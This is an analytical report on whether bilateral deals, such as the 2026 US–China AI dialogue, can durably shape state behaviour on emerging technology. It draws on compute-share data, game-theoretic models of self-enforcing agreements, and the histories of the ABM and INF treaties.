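# Bilateral and Multilateral Negotiation over Emerging Technologies: Whether Deals with Single Countries Last

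## What the claim says and what would count as a lasting effect

Governments that want to limit or shape a new technology can negotiate with one country at a time or write shared rules with many. States have used both methods for nuclear weapons since the 1960s and now use both for artificial intelligence (AI). Governments have met at global AI summits since 2023, while the United States and China have also held their own talks. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a standing AI dialogue between their two countries. That agreement has revived an old doubt about whether a deal with a single country changes that country's behavior for more than a few years.

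### Terms

A bilateral agreement is between two governments, such as the New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 to cap their long-range nuclear weapons. A multilateral agreement sets common rules among many governments and usually lets others join. The standard example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which has about 190 members. A small-group (or "minilateral") agreement is limited to a few chosen governments, but more than two. CeSIA's *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes one such arrangement: the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and the Netherlands and Japan, which control key points in the chip supply chain, help enforce the restrictions.

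One-by-one deals are bilateral deals that one powerful country makes with several others, each on its own terms. The United States makes its civil nuclear cooperation agreements this way. The United Arab Emirates gave up uranium enrichment in its 2009 agreement, but most other partners have made no such promise.

Any of these can be a treaty, which is binding under international law, or a political commitment, which is a public promise between governments without legal force. New START was a treaty. An example of a political commitment is the 2024 agreement between the United States and China that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, described in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). Verification is how one party checks that another keeps its promise; under New START, each side could make up to 18 on-site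 inspections a year. A consensus rule lets any participating state block a decision, as in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

### The claim in numbered steps

Spelled out, the argument against talks with single countries runs like this:

1. A two-party deal ends when either party leaves.
2. Each party often cannot check whether the other keeps its promises.
3. The technology changes faster than the parties can rewrite the terms.
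4. Countries outside the deal supply, copy or build what the deal restricts.
5. So negotiations with single countries do not shape what those countries do in the long run.

No prominent government or analyst appears to assert all five steps together this bluntly. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) sounds close, but its full title also includes advice not to count the two leaders out. Some people accept only one of the steps, and several of them would reject the conclusion.

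Exit is the least controversial step. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a multilateral treaty normally stays in force even if departures bring its membership below the number it needed to enter into force. A two-party treaty ends when either party leaves. The United States has withdrawn from two arms treaties with Russia this century, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019. But the behaviour a treaty required can continue after the treaty ends. A state may stay under an old limit for years because building past it costs money, or because it expects the other side to respond in kind.

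War on the Rocks, a defence-policy site, notes that the measures Trump and Xi agreed on have no enforcement or verification, and concludes that they are not arms control. The two leaders agreed on an incident channel, a standing line through which each government can warn the other of dangerous events involving AI. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, argues that the governments may not learn of these events themselves. No federal law obliges American developers to report safety incidents to their own government, and in China several agencies share the supervision of AI companies, some without the technical staff for it.

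Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been more hopeful that compliance can be checked. CeSIA quotes him suggesting that any computing cluster above an extremely high power threshold should submit to the equivalent of weapons inspectors, and guessing that there might be five such clusters in the world. He was arguing for a global body, but if so few sites matter, two governments could inspect them too.

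The pace of change is well documented. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) describe AI models as "moving targets" because a model's abilities can grow after release as outside parties train it further on their own data. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 each year since 2024, according to *AI chips*, a collection of estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At that rate, the computing power sold each quarter would grow about 16-fold during three years of treaty negotiations.

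Kerry and colleagues think it is premature to consolidate AI governance in a single body. They prefer many overlapping forums that can adapt at different speeds, and they do not conclude that governments should hold out for one worldwide agreement.

CeSIA's chapter starts from the premise that no country has a monopoly on AI development, so strict rules in the United States would leave developers in countries outside a deal free to build dangerous systems. James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, made a similar argument in defending China's presence at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. He said Britain could not protect its public while excluding one of the leading nations in AI. Trade records suggest how goods get around a restriction. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025.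 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Kerry and colleagues instead hold that, at least for military AI, any limits depend on the United States and China agreeing first, because no wider consensus can form until they do. In their view, other countries matter later.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also requires assuming that a country goes back to its old conduct once the deal has lapsed or become outdated. Weak checking and rapid technical change are as much a problem for an agreement among a hundred governments as for one between two, and probably more of a problem when every amendment needs a hundred signatures. So if negotiating with one country at a time is worse than negotiating with many, the reason must lie in the premises about exit and outsiders.

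### The case for dealing with one country

Two governments can act quickly. American officials proposed an AI dialogue to their Chinese counterparts shortly before the September 2026 summit. By 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) had quoted the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, saying that the work had begun and that an incident channel and an exchange of testing practices for advanced models would follow. Members of the World Health Organization, by contrast, decided in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic agreement and adopted a text in May 2025. The comparison somewhat favors the dialogue, since promising to talk commits governments to far less than a treaty does.

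Negotiations among fewer countries are faster partly because, under a consensus rule, each additional participant can block an agreement. Even without such a rule, Kerry and colleagues argue, a larger group of countries has less common ground.

Countries can also tailor a bilateral deal to the partner, and a large country can use what the partner wants from it as leverage. For example, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, Washington has been willing since January 2026 to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China. Exporters must show that American buyers do not lose out, and the Chinese customers must adopt procedures that support the export restrictions and make the chips available for independent testing in the United States. These are American licensing rules rather than a deal with Beijing, but it is hard to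 imagine a hundred governments agreeing on terms this specific to one buyer.

Secrecy is another consideration, because an inspector who can confirm that a data centre obeys a limit will probably learn other things about it. A government may accept that from one rival whose own sites it can visit in return, but not from an international staff that reports to dozens of governments. Bessent's case for the dialogue relies on this kind of two-way openness; War on the Rocks quotes him on the value of "more transparency" between the world's two leading AI powers. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a blunter view from former American officials, that the talks offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason to hold talks but a weaker reason to expect them to produce restraint.

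### Three tests of a lasting effect

A lasting effect is a change in what a state does that it would not have made anyway, and that survives new leaders, quarrels on other matters, and changes in the technology or its producers. An agreement has such an effect only if it passes three tests:

1. The state would not have acted this way without the agreement.
2. The change survives a new leader or an unrelated quarrel.
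3. The agreement still binds after the technology or its producers have changed.

The 2024 promise about nuclear weapons has lasted, but there is little evidence that it had an effect. It survived a change of US president, at least in spirit. War on the Rocks finds an echo of it in the Chinese account of the September 2026 summit, which affirmed that AI must stay under human control. The promise mentions no particular model, chip or supplier, so new technology will not soon make it obsolete. But for the United States it recorded existing policy, since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already said that a human would remain in the loop for decisions about using nuclear weapons. It is hard to know whether the promise changed anything in China, because Beijing publishes little about its nuclear command. A promise that requires no change in behavior can last a very long time, so survival alone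 is poor evidence that a deal worked.

American controls on satellite exports in the 1990s failed in a different way. According to CeSIA, the American share of the satellite market fell from 73% to 25% over a decade, while the restrictions sped up China's own development. These controls were one country's rules, not an agreement, but an agreement can fail in the same way if it stays in force while buyers find another producer.

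Terms that specify an amount of computing can become less effective without any new producer entering the market. As developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing, a fixed ceiling limits those abilities a little less each year, even if everyone complies.

A deal can fail these demanding tests and still be worth having. War on the Rocks would judge the new US–China measures as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make accidental escalation less likely. A warning line that averts one crisis and then falls into disuse has served its purpose, even if it has no lasting effect on how either country develops AI. It is also too early to tell whether the 2026 measures will last, since neither country has changed leader since September.

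### Who develops frontier AI, and where the compute is

How much a two-country deal can cover depends on how many countries build frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) and on who holds the compute (the chips, data centres and power) to train and run those models. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counts notable models by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates where AI chips have ended up. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investors' newsletter, reports more of Epoch AI's figures.

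| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5; Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom 1 each | Stanford HAI |
| New AI compute since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | about 18% (the remainder) | Epoch AI |
| New AI compute, first half of 2026 | 78% | no separate figure | no separate figure | Banyan Hill |

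The model counts are rough. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, for technical advances, historical importance or citations, and keeps adding to the list. That probably explains why the online chapter, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, has 59 American and 35 Chinese models for the same year. "Notable" is also a looser standard than "frontier". Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, all American-owned, as the largest frontier developers. Alibaba and DeepSeek are among the leading Chinese developers, and South Korea's LG released as many notable models in 2025 as DeepSeek did. Training compute is more concentrated. The writer Dror Poleg, using Epoch AI's database up to August 2026, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated total.

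何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that Epoch AI can estimate where chips are because almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan and so leave a trail in customs records. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but its share of computing power is much lower because many of them are weaker models. Its domestic supply will not close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to provide less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia's.

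The country where AI chips are located may not be the country whose companies own or use them. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and Chinese developers rent machines abroad. ServerNews reports that a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts China's total access in 2026 at the equivalent of 4.6 million Nvidia H100 chips, about 1 million of them through foreign cloud services. The study projects that the cloud portion will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Smuggling makes China's compute harder to measure. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China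 Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses compute unless something like a know-your-customer rule makes providers identify their clients.

Even with that uncertainty, an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover about four-fifths of the compute added since 2022 and nearly all the training of notable models. Few two-party deals on any technology could cover so much, so outsiders are much less of a worry, at least for frontier development in 2026. They are still a concern because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, as Stanford HAI notes, and Taiwan would not be a party to the agreement.

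Compute is also an imperfect guide to how capable a country's models are. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times China's training compute, but that the best Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model 2.7% ahead in March 2026. If China can follow that closely with a sixteenth of the compute, a third country with a modest share might be able to as well.

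The imbalance makes the bargain awkward, since an equal ceiling on compute would constrain the United States long before it constrained China. It also limits what Washington could gain from separate deals with other countries, because all its possible partners besides China share the remaining 18% or so of compute.

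## How the number of parties changes the incentives

No court can make a government keep a treaty, so an agreement between states lasts only while each party would rather keep it than break it. Economists call an agreement that meets this condition self-enforcing. Two simple models, one of a pair of rivals and one of a large group, show how hard the condition is to meet.

### Two rivals

The standard model of two rivals is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side chooses between restraint and racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use it to lay out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task. In their table, each country gets 3 units of benefit if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by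 racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this picture of AI is wrong, for reasons discussed below.

The gloomy result holds for a single round. The United States and China deal with each other year after year, and a country that breaks an agreement today loses what the agreement would have brought it later. Whether that loss is large enough to keep it honest depends on four quantities:

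- B is how much more a year of mutual restraint is worth to a country than a year of racing.
- T is the one-time gain from breaking the deal first, after which both sides race.
- d is the discount factor, or what one unit of benefit next year is worth today. At d = 0.95, next year's dollar is worth 95 cents.
- q is the chance in any year that the deal ends for outside reasons, such as an election or a quarrel over trade.

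Count racing as zero. A country that keeps the deal gets B this year. Next year it gets B again if the deal has survived, which has a chance of 1 − q, and that prospect is worth d(1 − q)B today. Each later year is worth d(1 − q) times the year before it, and the whole series adds up to B/(1 − d(1 − q)). A country that breaks the deal gets T and then nothing. So restraint holds if

B / (1 − d(1 − q)) ≥ T

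Solving for q gives the highest yearly risk of an outside collapse that the deal can bear:

q ≤ 1 − (1 − B/T) / d

With d = 0.95, the limits are these:

| Yearly gain from restraint (B) | One-time gain from breaking (T) | Highest yearly risk (q) | Average life of a deal at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 47% | about 2 years |
| 1 | 4 | 21% | about 5 years |
| 2 | 19 | 5.8% | about 17 years |
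| 1 | 19 | 0.3% | about 360 years |

When B is 2 and T is 4, breaking the deal brings in only as much as two years of restraint. Each side can expect the deal to collapse within about two years and still do better by keeping it until then. At stakes this modest, easy exit does little damage. (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table happens to have the same ratio of B to T, though they warn readers to rely only on the order of their numbers.)

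At T = 19, a near-decisive advantage, the limit drops to 5.8% a year. If each American presidential election had a one-in-four chance of ending the deal, the risk spread over four years would be about 7% a year. That is over the limit, so either government would do better to break the deal now than to wait and see who wins.

A deal of this kind cannot last if a country expects to gain enough by breaking it. Even with no outside risk, restraint worth 2 a year adds up to only 40 at this discount factor, so a country that expected to gain more than 40 by breaking the deal would break it. The extreme case is what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The loser could not retaliate in later rounds, so repetition would not help. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, makes the same point about surprise attacks. Where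 attackers have the advantage, an attack changes what the victim can do afterwards, and the situation resembles a game played only once.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain complete domination. They also argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophes that would hurt the winner too, including nuclear instability. In the model's terms, they think T is smaller and B larger than advocates of racing suppose, and either difference makes a deal easier to keep. Much of the disagreement over whether a US–China deal could hold is probably about T, and diplomats can't resolve that through better drafting.

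Outsiders affect the deal mainly through B. If a third country keeps racing while the two parties hold back, the parties gain less safety than they hoped and also fall behind that country. If this halves B to 1, the limit at T = 19 falls to about 0.3% a year. It is hard to think of an agreement between rivals that either side would consider that secure.

Patience matters a lot when the stakes are high. With B back at 2, lowering d from 0.95 to 0.90 cuts the limit from 5.8% to 0.6% at T = 19, but only from 47% to 44% at T = 4. Oye expects leaders in their final term to discount the future more than those seeking re-election, and Donald Trump, who agreed to the 2026 dialogue, is in his last term.

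The idea behind q also appears in a footnote to Oye's essay. Governments may discount a future benefit because they value it less, or because events may interrupt it. The footnote also addresses an old objection to the whole approach. If both sides know which round is the last, each will cheat in that round. Expecting this, each will also cheat in the round before, and so on back to the first. Oye thinks the objection has limited force in international relations, since governments rarely know when the last round will come. It has more force for a treaty with a fixed expiry date, unless the parties expect to renew it.

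The formula makes real agreements look easier to sustain than they are, because it assumes that each side sees a breach at once and can respond. Oye gives several reasons why this assumption may fail. The parties may disagree about what counts as a breach, as Washington and Moscow did over the terms of détente in the 1970s. They may be unable to detect a breach. Even if they detect it, domestic politics may keep them from responding, because it is harder to win support for a policy that changes with the rival's conduct than for a fixed one. A breach that stays hidden for three years gives the violator three years of advantage, which means a larger T.

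### Many countries

When there are many countries, each is also tempted to stay outside the agreement and enjoy its benefits. Suppose that each country that restrains itself loses c by doing so and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b. If k countries restrain themselves, each of them gets kb − c and every other country gets kb. A group of k countries gains from restraint only if kb ≥ c, and the smallest such group is the self-enforcing one.

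Suppose each country that accepts restraint loses c = 5, and its restraint gives every country, including itself, a benefit of b = 2. A country acting alone has a net loss of 3. Two countries get 4 each and still have a net loss of 1, while three get 6 each, for a net gain of 1. None of the three will leave, because the remaining two would then be losing from restraint and would give it up, and the country that left would fall from 1 to 0. Nobody else will join, because an outsider already gets 6 without restraining itself and would net only 3 (8 minus 5) as a fourth member.

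Inviting more countries does not help. If ten countries share the problem, each would gain 15 under full participation, for a total of 150. The three-member treaty produces a total gain of 45, of which the seven outsiders receive 42. If a hundred countries share the problem, still only three restrain themselves, and the treaty produces about 3% of the gain from full participation.

Barrett studied self-enforcing treaties in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), and in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998) he derives nearly the same rule. In his version, the number of cooperating countries is the smallest whole number greater than c/b. Here c/b is 2.5, so he also gets three. The rules differ only when c/b is a whole number. If c = 4 and b = 2, two countries exactly break even. That is enough under the simple rule, but Barrett requires a third so that members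 come out ahead. In his own example, five countries face a cost of 4 and a benefit of 3, so two cooperate and three free ride.

Repetition made cooperation possible between the two rivals, but Barrett shows that it often can't do the same for a large group, even when governments are extremely patient, because retaliation hurts the countries that carry it out. Suppose that all ten countries in the example have joined and one cheats. The others are supposed to suspend their own restraint for a while as the cheat makes amends by restraining itself alone. During that time, each of the nine gets 2. If they forgive the cheat and resume full cooperation, each gets 15. They will want to forgive, and a country that foresees this has no reason to fear retaliation. The threat is believable with only three members, when each gets 2 from punishing and 1 from forgiving, but it fails with four, when each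 gets 3 from forgiving.

The number of countries that can sustain a treaty depends on the problem. Barrett gives a case in which 150 countries can sustain full cooperation. Contributing costs each country 149 and gives every country a benefit of 1, so when all 150 contribute, each gains only 1 on balance. In his model, a treaty can include every country only when the gains from cooperation are small.

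Barrett thinks non-members are a greater problem for treaties than cheating by members, which is the usual worry. The worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that deters countries from leaving will deter them from cheating too. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett (1999) faults the negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change for focusing on targets and timetables when they needed ways to secure participation and enforcement.

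Agreements can secure participation by penalizing countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals restricts trade between members and non-members, and Barrett credits that threat with deterring free riders. His basic model leaves out such threats because it covers only benefits that members cannot withhold from anyone. A limit on AI development that lowered the chance of a global accident would fit the model, since every country would benefit. If the agreement also gave members access to advanced chips, it would fall outside the model and might attract more countries, because members can refuse to sell chips to outsiders.

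In the worked example, a deal between two countries would never start, because two are too few to gain from it. Two equal countries gain from restraint only if b is at least half of c. But Barrett treats all countries as identical, while acknowledging that they are not. They differ greatly in AI, where about four-fifths of the compute added since 2022 is in the United States and China. If restraint by each of two large countries were worth 4 to every country and still cost 5, the two would each net 3 even if no other country joined. The model is therefore much less discouraging for a bilateral AI deal than its main result suggests, as long as outsiders remain small.

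### Fewer parties and what they give up

Oye offers several reasons, besides free riding, why larger groups find it harder to cooperate. One is that negotiation itself takes more effort. Two governments managed to work out what each could accept under extreme pressure during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, but several governments failed to do so in the summer of 1914.

A larger group is more likely to include a government that cares little about the future or is too weak at home to keep its promises. If one government in ten were like that, the chance of including at least one would be 19% for a pair and 88% for a group of twenty. Retaliation is also harder to confine to the country that cheated. In a two-party deal, the injured side can retaliate against the cheater alone, but in a larger group, a country that responds to a breach by abandoning restraint harms all the other members, who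 may then abandon it as well.

Governments can respond by building institutions or by cutting the number of players. Institutions help by defining what counts as a breach and letting members punish it selectively. Oye's example is CoCom, the committee through which Japan and the members of NATO agreed on which goods to keep from the Soviet Union. A member that sold something not on the common list gave the others no cause to retaliate. But creating such a body already takes a good deal of cooperation, so governments that struggle to cooperate, and therefore most need an institution, will find it hardest to build one.

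Having fewer parties makes agreement more likely but limits what the agreement can achieve. It also harms countries outside the deal, which may then try to undermine or widen it. Oye saw both reactions in the trade blocs of the 1930s. Britain, losing markets, sought privileged access to its empire and worked against preferential deals among other countries. The United States lowered barriers for selected partners.

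Some problems cannot be solved by a smaller group of countries. A government can open its market to one country and keep it closed to the rest, but it cannot run an embargo that way, because a single supplier that refuses to take part can give the target what it needs. Controls on AI chips are much more like an embargo than a trade deal, so Washington needed the Netherlands and Japan to take part. A bilateral promise about how two governments will use or test their own models is less vulnerable to countries that stay out.

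Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane wrote the closing essay of the 1985 collection that Oye's essay opened. In Oye's summary, they argue that common institutions reinforce reciprocity between pairs of states, and that states have done best when they relied on both.

In their work on the design of international institutions, Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal argue that a large membership can help when the dispute is over who gets what. Thompson and Verdier, who review this literature in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, suggest one possible reason, which is that countries negotiating in a large group can discuss more issues at once, and an offer that one country declines may suit another. But agreements with more members tend to require less of each. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom found that wide participation makes enforcement difficult unless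 the terms are weak enough for the most reluctant state to accept. Michael Gilligan replied that the trade-off between wide membership and demanding terms disappears if members can take on different obligations.

### Bargaining over the terms

Most of these arguments take the terms of the deal as given and are about whether anyone will keep them. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that in almost every field, governments first face the problem of agreeing on terms. Many possible treaties would leave both sides better off than no treaty, but the two sides rank those treaties differently, and each has reason to bluff about the least it would accept.

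A long future makes a treaty easier to enforce, as the formula for two rivals shows. Fearon points out that it can also make the treaty harder to agree on, because whoever gets the better terms will enjoy them for longer, so governments may hold out instead of signing. Suppose one draft would give a country 2 a year and a better draft would give it 3. At d = 0.95, the country gains by holding out for the better draft even if that takes seven years. At d = 0.6, it would lose by waiting even one year. Fearon thinks this explains the early arms competition of the Cold War better than the older theory, in which a long future simply favors cooperation.

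A bilateral negotiation has fewer possible objectors than a multilateral one, but the two parties can still hold out against each other for years. The United States and China could do so over how to limit compute. They have unequal amounts of it, so an equal ceiling and a proportional one would favor different sides. This imbalance may also help explain why they began with an incident channel, where the terms matter less.

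Uniform rules might reduce delay in negotiations. Thompson and Verdier cite Bård Harstad's argument that countries in separate negotiations strategically put off revealing what they want. If all countries will get the same terms, they gain nothing by hiding their preferences.

### When governments choose each form

Thompson and Verdier start from a founder, a leading country or small group willing to pay others to change their behavior. A multilateral treaty offers every country the same terms, so the terms must be good enough for the country that loses most by complying. The others then receive more than they needed, an excess Thompson and Verdier call the member surplus. Bilateral deals avoid it because the founder can give each country just enough. But every deal takes time and money to negotiate and supervise, and the number of deals can grow quickly. If every pair among 100 countries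 needed its own deal, there would be 4,950 deals.

In a small example of the trade-off, a founder wants five countries to join, and compliance costs them 1, 1, 2, 2 and 10. Under a uniform treaty, the founder must pay each country 10, or 50 in total. Separate deals that only cover each country's compliance cost would total 16, so the treaty gives members a surplus of 34. If each agreement also costs 2 to negotiate, the treaty costs 52 and the five separate deals cost 26. The cheapest choice, at 22, is to pay four countries 2 each under one treaty and make a separate deal with the fifth. The founder will leave the fifth country out if its participation is worth less than the 12 that its deal costs.

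Thompson and Verdier conclude that multilateral treaties suit cases in which negotiating is expensive and countries' compliance costs are similar, while bilateral deals suit cases in which negotiating is inexpensive and compliance costs vary widely. Where negotiating is expensive and compliance costs also vary widely, they expect founders to combine the two and to exclude more countries than in the other cases.

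*The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism* examines why governments put trade under a single multilateral agreement, the GATT, but rely on some 2,000 bilateral treaties to protect companies and individuals from double taxation, although the economic reasons for cooperating are much alike. According to Thompson and Verdier, Thomas Rixen's answer is that two countries can more easily agree by themselves on how to divide tax revenue, provided that their agreement doesn't affect third parties. When it does, a multilateral agreement works better. Limits on frontier AI do affect third parties, because a country outside the deal can use the pause to catch up and also benefits from any reduction in the danger.

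The rules against the spread of nuclear weapons combine a multilateral treaty that applies to nearly every country with bilateral security guarantees from the United States to particular countries. In *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, Verdier regards such one-to-one diplomacy as an efficient part of a multilateral system, not its opposite. AI probably calls for a similar mix. The United States and China would have to give up far more to comply than a country with no frontier developers, and terms generous enough for those two would be far too generous for everyone else.

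### Numbers against coverage

The formula for two rivals can also give a rough estimate of the risk and benefit of adding a party. Suppose each party has a 2% chance every year of leaving for outside reasons, and any departure ends the deal. With two parties, the yearly risk of the deal ending is 4%, well below the 5.8% limit for B = 2 and T = 19. With three, it is 5.9%, just over the limit. But if the third party's restraint raised B by only a tenth, the limit would rise to 6.9% and the deal would hold.

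Ten parties face a risk of about 18%, and B would have to more than double, to about 4.3, to hold them together. Multilateral treaties normally stay in force when a member leaves, which avoids much of this problem, although the remaining members still have to tolerate free riders.

Theory supports the claim that agreement is easier with fewer parties, which is one part of the case for bilateral deals. It does not show that those parties control enough of the technology for their agreement to work. If they do not, outsiders lower B, which makes the deal less stable as well as less useful. Whether two countries are enough depends on who else can build or supply what they have agreed to restrict.

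## How two-party agreements end

In the formula for two rivals, q was the yearly chance that something outside the deal would end it. Real agreements can end when a government gives notice under a withdrawal clause, when they expire, or when the parties stop doing what they promised. American nuclear agreements with Moscow or Pyongyang have ended in all three ways.

### Leaving a treaty, step by step

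A government needs a right to leave a treaty, which usually comes from a withdrawal clause setting out how a party may leave and how much notice it must give. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty without such a clause is presumed not to allow a party to leave on its own, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) describes how North Korea tried in 1997 to leave a human rights covenant that has no withdrawal clause. The United Nations rejected the attempt, and by 2000 North Korea was submitting reports under the covenant again.

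A government leaving a two-party agreement gives notice, most often of six or twelve months, and remains legally bound by the agreement during that time. Most treaties do not require a reason. Arms control treaties often do, and typically allow a party to leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". But the departing government judges this for itself, so in practice it only has to write a letter of explanation.

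Six months' notice is a reasonable warning when weapons take years to build, but it is a much weaker protection in AI. If the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow by more than half during those six months.

Under domestic law, leaving a treaty is usually easier than joining one. Two-thirds of the US Senate must approve a treaty, but the president can end one alone. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* notes that the president could decide that extraordinary events had occurred, and give notice, without consulting Congress. *Rejoining Treaties*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, finds that historical practice supports this power, and American courts have so far declined to review it. In other countries, too, the executive usually carries out a withdrawal by itself, according to Helfer's *Treaty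 Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*. A political commitment is even easier to abandon, because a government can drop it without notice or a vote.

When one party withdraws from a two-party treaty and the notice period runs out, the treaty ends because the remaining party has nobody left to owe its obligations to. A multilateral treaty continues among the other members, so a government that changes its mind can return. Helfer recounts how the United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO in the 1970s and 1980s to press for changes, and later rejoined both. A government that regrets leaving a two-party treaty needs the other side's consent to a new one and, in the United States, another two-thirds vote in the Senate.

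Making exit harder may not help. Helfer (2005) compares a withdrawal clause to an insurance policy, since governments will accept deeper commitments if they know they can leave a deal that turns bad. If the conditions for leaving are too strict, some governments will refuse to sign, and others will sign and then break the treaty while remaining members. Negotiators can instead make the ending less abrupt. Many bilateral investment treaties protect existing investments for 10 to 20 years after the treaty ends. An AI agreement could similarly require both governments to keep protecting any secrets their inspectors learned.

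### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972–2002

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It limited defences against long-range missiles, on the reasoning that a country able to shoot down incoming missiles might feel safe enough to strike first, and that its rival would build more missiles to get through. According to Dawn's summary of the terms, *The ABM Treaty* (2001), each side could have one defensive system at one site and accepted strict limits on testing. The Soviet Union defended Moscow. The United States deactivated its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

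The ABM Treaty had no expiry date. On 13 December 2001, George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002. The notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, justifies leaving by the danger from terrorists and from other states that were developing long-range missiles. It contains no accusation against Russia and describes relations with Moscow as "cooperative rather than adversarial".

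It is hard to say how much the ABM Treaty restrained the United States in the 1970s, since the country gave up even the one missile defense site it could have kept. The evidence is better for the treaty's final years. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Bush wanted to conduct tests the treaty prohibited. He gave notice of withdrawal only after failing to get Russia's approval for them, so the treaty had probably kept the United States from running those tests earlier.

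The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty at first seemed to do little damage. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin's response to the U.S. decision to withdraw* (2001), Putin called the decision a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security. Three weeks before the withdrawal took effect, the two presidents signed another treaty, in which each side promised to have no more than 1,700 to 2,200 strategic warheads deployed by the end of 2012. Bush told the Senate that he and Putin had wanted a binding document that would outlast both their presidencies, but either side could leave it on three months' notice without citing any extraordinary event. But in 2018, Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the ABM withdrawal.

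### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987–2019

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all ground-launched missiles, nuclear and conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty's text, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, set a schedule for destroying the longer-range missiles in two phases, the first ending 29 months after the treaty entered into force. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

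Inspectors first checked how many missiles each side had and where it kept them. After that, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the treaty allowed up to 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, for a total of up to 185 for each side. The inspections ended in 2001, and the treaty continued without them for its last 18 years.

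The INF Treaty survived a severe test when one of its two parties, the Soviet Union, dissolved. The United States treated twelve former Soviet republics as Soviet successors under the treaty, and Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* lists six with sites that American inspectors could visit. Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine actively took part in carrying it out.

Officially, the treaty ended because of a Russian cruise missile called the 9M729. According to the American account, published as an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019), Russia began developing the missile in secret in the mid-2000s and tested it to distances well over 500 kilometres. Russia denied this and accused the United States of its own violations. The timing suggests that the end of inspections may have made cheating easier, but inspectors could visit only the sites named in the agreement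 and might not have found a new missile anyway.

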